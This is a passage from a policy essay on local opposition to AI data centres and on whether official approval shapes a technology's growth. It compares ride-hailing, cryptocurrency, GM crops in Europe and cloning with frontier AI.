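That could change if a state issued permits only to data centres whose users had passed a safety audit, much as British Columbia opened its timber only to contractors with acceptable safety standards. The AI Policy Institute's poll suggests voters would like such a rule, although strict audits might stop some developers from building.

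### Paying residents or building elsewhere

Companies can also try to buy consent. University of Virginia researchers surveyed more than 3,200 adults in June and asked those who didn't support a local data center what one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, and paying that to everyone in a median-sized county would cost about $240 million, according to the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026).

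About 83 percent of the people surveyed were non-supporters. If $10,000 persuaded half of them, support would rise from 17 percent to nearly 60 percent, enough to win a local vote. The payments would add 12 percent to the cost of a $2 billion project like the one Google proposed in Hermantown, Minnesota, but less than 3 percent to a commitment the size of Anthropic's $9.1 billion contract with Riot. A company racing for a very large prize might consider that cheap. But people might not accept the price they named in a survey, and 22 percent of non-supporters wanted more than $1 million. The median price was $50,000 in households with incomes above $150,000.

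Paying for electricity would address a common complaint more directly. Navigator Research tested two replies to the claim that data centers bring economic development. A reply that supported building them while making technology companies pay their fair share scored a net +44, against +4 for one that supported slowing or stopping construction. This suggests that many opponents would accept a data center on better terms. In New York, Hochul's wider plan would make large developers contribute to grid upgrades. A company can also generate its own power, but neighbors may raise new objections if it uses gas turbines.

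If residents won't agree, a developer can look for another county. When Google made its proposal in Hermantown, the nearby city of Superior, Wisconsin, responded with its own one-year moratorium, which couldn't stop a project across the state line. Clark and Halsey note that some places with falling property-tax revenue welcome data centers, and that the US Navy has invited companies to build on its bases. Goochland County in Virginia created a special zone that avoids fights over individual approvals. But a county's support can also fade, as it did in Virginia when a county gave up its legal defense of a site for as many as 37 data center buildings, according to The Spokesman-Review.

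Developers could avoid more of the American opposition by building abroad. A survey by the research firm Public First found much less support for data centers in the United States than in other countries, according to ITIF, a think tank that wants more of them built. Leahy and Alfour expected developers to respond to an American ban by moving abroad or improving their algorithms. But a new site needs its own permits and grid connection, which take time, and Data Center Watch has begun to find organized opposition in Europe, Australia and South Africa. An American developer may also need an export license for its best chips, in which case it would need approval from the Commerce Department instead of a county council.

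## Technologies that grew or stalled without official approval

Other industries faced hostile officials before frontier AI did, and some grew anyway. Uber and its rivals broke taxi rules in many cities, and cryptocurrency survived bans and lawsuits. But genetically modified (GM) crops stalled in Europe, and no one is known to have cloned a human. Four factors help explain the difference: who controlled the resource each technology depended on, whether those in control cared about official approval, whether the work could move abroad, and how large the potential reward was.

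### The trouble with choosing cases

People who want to slow AI often look to history for encouragement. Grace argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that not building a dangerous machine is an obvious option that deserves at least some thought. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), legal scholar Matthijs Maas points to a surprising number of promising technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, although many had thought them inevitable.

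AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects only cases in which someone had a lot to gain from a technology but gave it up because of harms that wouldn't directly affect them. A company that drops a product for fear of lawsuits doesn't count. Maas uses a broader test. When he described his survey on LessWrong, he had found about 160 candidates, but he warned that many needed much more investigation.

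A list like this shows that restraint happens, but not how often. A count of 160 is impressive if people went ahead with 200 other tempting technologies, but restraint is rare if they went ahead with 20,000. Some cases may also only look like restraint. Electric cars lost to gasoline cars for most of the twentieth century largely because their batteries were poor, so counting that as a moral choice would overestimate the power of disapproval. Ride-hailing, cryptocurrency, GM crops and cloning are famous partly because of how they turned out, so they can show how approval matters but not how often it does.

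### Ride-hailing

Uber started in 2009. Its cheapest American service lets ordinary drivers carry passengers in their own cars. Many cities required a taxi license for this and issued very few, but Uber usually started without asking. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Barry and Pollman, 2016) describes changing the law as part of Uber's business plan. The company reportedly ignored an order to stop in San Francisco, its first city, and it paid its drivers' fines in Paris. At times it cut fares so far that it was in effect paying people to ride, because politicians hesitate to ban a service with many customers.

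When Virginia ordered Uber to stop in 2014, the company sent its customers the contact details of the official responsible, and hundreds of them emailed him. Uber also hired lobbyists, and within 48 hours the state's transportation secretary had told the department to leave Uber's drivers alone. In 2015 New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, wanted to limit the company's growth. Uber added a "de Blasio" button to its app that showed a 25-minute wait for a car, and city hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days. The mayor dropped the plan, but the city capped the number of ride-hailing vehicles in 2018.

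*By the People and for the People* (Wen, Walker and Yue, 2024) counted 130 local bans on ride-hailing in 64 American cities between 2009 and 2019. Ride-hailing companies responded by asking states to override the cities, and in 2016 Uber had 370 lobbyists in 44 states. States where the companies asked customers to petition lawmakers were more than four times as likely to legalize the service. These states also adopted about 75 percent more of the safety rules that the companies opposed, such as fingerprint checks and yearly vehicle inspections. Wen and colleagues don't claim that the petitions caused either result. However, Uber organized far fewer petitions after 2015 and kept hiring lobbyists, which would make sense if it had noticed that states with petitions adopted more of these rules.

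Investors valued Uber at more than $60 billion while it was still fighting over its legal status in many places, so they evidently hadn't waited for official approval. *Uber Über Regulation* found that 31 of the 40 largest American cities approved ride-hailing companies. *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption* (Collier, Dubal and Carter, 2018) describes how Uber successfully disregarded the old rules and lawmakers then wrote new ones on terms it found acceptable. In the third quarter of 2026, Uber handled 4.1 billion trips and deliveries, and customers paid $59.8 billion for its services, according to secwatch.observer's *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B* (2026).

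Bans worked better when governments enforced them quickly across a whole country. *Regulating Uber* (Thelen, 2018) explains that in Germany, the national taxi association took the dispute to courts and regulators before Uber could build a loyal following, and the existing rules nearly shut the company down. Uber also failed to get its cheapest service accepted in Dutch law, according to *Institutional Entrepreneurship in the Platform Economy*.

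Barry and Pollman found something similar in the United States. Napster, which let people share music files, and Aereo, which streamed broadcast television, were sued under national copyright law. Both lost in federal court and went bankrupt, Napster despite its popularity. In some states, people can go to prison for running a money-transfer business without a license, which made payment startups more cautious than Uber.

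Uber didn't need officials' respect because drivers wanted the income and passengers wanted the rides. It still needed permission wherever a government was willing to enforce a ban.

### Cryptocurrency

Some early bitcoin investors had a similar attitude to the law. In 2013 Marc Andreessen, who later gave $25 million to Leading the Future, relayed a lawyer's prediction that regulators would fight over who got to regulate bitcoin. The lawyer, whom Barry and Pollman quote, said the job of venture capitalists was "to sneak through the fight".

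China tried especially hard to stop cryptocurrency. In 2021 it cracked down on bitcoin mining, in which warehouses full of specialized computers compete to process transactions and earn new coins, and declared all cryptocurrency trading illegal. Nearly half of the world's bitcoin mining was in China that spring. The computing power used to mine bitcoin fell by about half within two months, but recovered by the end of the year as miners moved to the United States, Kazakhstan and elsewhere. Some miners continued to operate secretly in China.

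American regulators relied more on lawsuits. In June 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, and Coinbase, the largest American one. In November Binance pleaded guilty to criminal charges in a separate case and agreed to pay $4.3 billion. Bitcoin's price still rose by about 155 percent that year. Part of the rise was a recovery from a steep fall in 2022, and some buyers were betting that the SEC would soon approve funds that hold bitcoin.

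The SEC approved 11 such funds on January 10, 2024. By the end of the year, investors had put about $35 billion more into them than they had taken out. All the bitcoin in existence was worth about $900 billion on the day of the approval, so the new money came to

**$35 billion ÷ $900 billion ≈ 4 percent**

This is only a rough measure of what approval added. It may be too high, because some of these investors would otherwise have bought bitcoin directly, or too low, because new money can raise bitcoin's total market value by much more than the amount invested. Bitcoin gained about 120 percent in 2024, less than in the year of the lawsuits, and nearly half of that gain came after Donald Trump won the presidential election in November.

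The SEC approved funds that hold bitcoin only reluctantly. It had refused them for years, until a federal court ruled in August 2023 that one of its refusals was arbitrary. Even after approving them, its chair, Gary Gensler, said the agency "did not approve or endorse bitcoin". Financial advisers and some pension funds bought the new funds anyway, because they had been waiting for a legal and convenient way to invest rather than for the SEC's endorsement, and they could now hold bitcoin through an ordinary brokerage account.

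The GENIUS Act, the stablecoin law that Trump signed in July 2025, is closer to what critics of modest AI laws have in mind. Stablecoins are digital tokens meant to stay worth one dollar each. The law requires issuers to hold a dollar of safe assets for every token and to report on those assets every month. The stablecoins in circulation were worth about $205 billion at the start of 2025, roughly $260 billion at the signing, and a little over $300 billion at the end of the year. That is growth of almost 4 percent a month before the signing and about 3 percent a month after it. This is an early and imperfect test, because investors had expected the law and its main rules could take effect as late as January 2027.

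The best support for the legitimization charge in the history of these technologies is the share price of Circle, a large American issuer of stablecoins. It rose by about a third the day after the Senate passed the GENIUS Act in June, although it had lost the whole gain by the end of the year. Investors evidently thought, at least for a while, that the law would be worth billions of dollars to a company that complied with it. But the law also gives issuers a license that banks and payment companies can rely on when they decide whom to work with, whereas SB 53 gives frontier developers no new legal rights.

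### Genetically modified crops in Europe

GM crops got official approval early, but it didn't help them much. The European Union approved imports of GM soybeans in 1996, and two British supermarket chains began selling cheap, clearly labeled GM tomato purée that year. It sold well at first. But in March 1996, after years of assuring people that beef was safe, the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to humans, and many Europeans became less willing to believe officials about food. In 1998 and 1999 the big British supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own-brand products, although these ingredients were still legal.

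Governments were turning against the crops at about the same time. The EU approved no new ones from October 1998 until May 2004, when it approved a GM sweet corn for import. Several member states had blocked applications, although the EU never formally adopted a moratorium. In 2008, France banned the main GM maize that European farmers could plant, and Germany followed in 2009. In 2015, 19 member states used a new rule to keep GM crops out of all or part of their territory.

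The bans on GM crops and the crops' bad reputation had different effects. Spain kept GM maize legal, and its farmers planted more than 100,000 hectares of it, mostly for animal feed. The EU also imports around 30 million tonnes of soy a year, most of it GM and most of it for animals. Shoppers rarely notice, since meat from animals that ate GM feed doesn't need a label. So national bans probably stopped some farmers from planting GM crops, while public distrust kept GM ingredients off supermarket shelves even where they were legal.

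The industry could also grow outside the EU. Farmers worldwide planted 1.7 million hectares of GM crops in 1996 and about 190 million in 2019, when the EU had about 112,000, or 0.06 percent of the total. In 2012 the German chemical company BASF announced it was moving the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina because so many European consumers, farmers and politicians rejected the technology.

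European opinion did affect some decisions abroad. Monsanto shelved a GM wheat in 2004 after farmers in the United States and Canada worried that buyers in Europe and Japan would refuse their exports. European shoppers had little reason to change their minds, because the main benefits of GM crops went to farmers and seed companies.

The EU had approved GM soybeans, but British supermarkets controlled access to shoppers and cared much more about what shoppers thought than about that approval. If a community distrusts both AI companies and the government, a state safety certificate may have as little effect on it as the EU's approval had on British shoppers.

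### Cloning and heritable gene editing

In February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Within two weeks President Bill Clinton barred federal money for human cloning. Nineteen European countries signed a treaty against it the next January, and Britain made it a crime in 2001. Congress never banned human cloning, although several states did, and the Food and Drug Administration claimed the authority to stop it. Clonaid, a company founded by a religious sect, claimed in 2002 that it had cloned a baby but never produced evidence.

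Human cloning, which Miller gives as an example of what public revulsion can achieve, may have stalled more because of technical difficulty and weak demand, as the electric car did. Dolly was the only lamb that survived from 277 reconstructed eggs, and scientists didn't clone a monkey by the same method until 2017. Even if doctors could have cloned a child safely, few people would have paid for it, since infertile couples nearly always have better options.

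Heritable gene editing is a better test because the tools are cheap and work reasonably well. This means changing an embryo's genes so that the resulting person can pass the changes on. In November 2018 a Chinese scientist, He Jiankui, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. More than 100 Chinese scientists quickly condemned him. His university dismissed him in January 2019, and that December a court sentenced him to three years in prison for practicing medicine illegally.

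Chinese guidelines had forbidden pregnancies with edited embryos since 2003 but had no clear criminal penalty, and they failed to deter He Jiankui. In the five years after his announcement, nobody else publicly reported the birth of an edited baby. A Russian biologist, Denis Rebrikov, said in 2019 that he planned to edit embryos too but would wait for official permission. Russia's health ministry called the idea premature.

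The effect of the bans is hard to separate from the effect of professional disapproval. About 75 countries prohibited heritable editing by 2020, and Congress had barred the FDA from considering applications since the end of 2015. Embryologists and fertility clinics control the skills and equipment that the work requires. They need licenses, and depend on colleagues, journals and patients who might shun them for breaking the rules. Someone determined could have moved to a country without a ban, but would have gained little, because most couples at risk of passing on a serious disease can already avoid it by testing their embryos.

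Disapproval can also weaken over time. In 2025 an American startup called Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether doctors could safely edit embryos to prevent inherited disease.

### What frontier AI has in common with them

| | Who controlled the scarce resource? | Did they care about official approval? | Could the work move abroad? | How large was the prize? |
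|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ride-hailing** | Drivers and passengers | Very little | No, because the service is local | Large |
| **Cryptocurrency** | Miners, exchanges and banks | Miners little, banks a lot | Yes, within months | Large |
| **GM crops in Europe** | Supermarkets and farmers | Less than they cared about customers | Yes | Large for seed companies, small for shoppers |
| **Cloning and gene editing** | Embryologists and clinics | A lot | Yes, but few tried | Small |
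| **Frontier AI** | Chipmakers, investors, skilled staff, power companies and local governments | Investors little, the others in different ways | Slowly, and often only with an export license | Very large |

Like Uber, frontier developers grew before lawmakers had written rules for them, and some have asked a higher level of government to override lower ones. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, worked on earlier regulatory fights as a political strategist at Airbnb, which spent $8.4 million in 2015 to defeat a San Francisco ballot measure that would have restricted short-term rentals. Barry and Pollman report that more than 2,000 volunteers knocked on over 285,000 doors for that campaign.

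Uber's strategy suits local rules with small fines, but the federal government controls the permission that frontier developers need most. Uber reportedly kept driving in San Francisco, whereas Anthropic obeyed the June export order within hours. A developer could ask its users to email Congress, but if AI followed the pattern Wen and colleagues found in ride-hailing, those users might get stricter safety rules than the company wanted.

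Bitcoin mines and AI data centers are both buildings full of specialized chips that need a lot of cheap electricity. But frontier developers couldn't leave a country as fast as the miners left China, because their largest sites need far more power than most mines and their best chips may need an export license.

Frontier AI differs from human cloning most clearly in the reward it offers. Like embryologists, AI researchers have rare skills and care what their colleagues think of them, so professional condemnation could in principle badly hurt a developer. But the AI field is divided. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees asked for tools to slow AI development while continuing to work on it, whereas hardly any embryologists defended He Jiankui.

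People who live near a proposed data center have more in common with European shoppers in the 1990s, who saw little benefit for themselves in GM food. But a shopper who avoided GM food could buy something else for about the same price, while a programmer who stops using AI may fall behind at work. AI companies could therefore keep most of their customers even if communities across the United States refused to host data centers, whereas European supermarkets had nothing to gain from stocking food their own customers didn't want.
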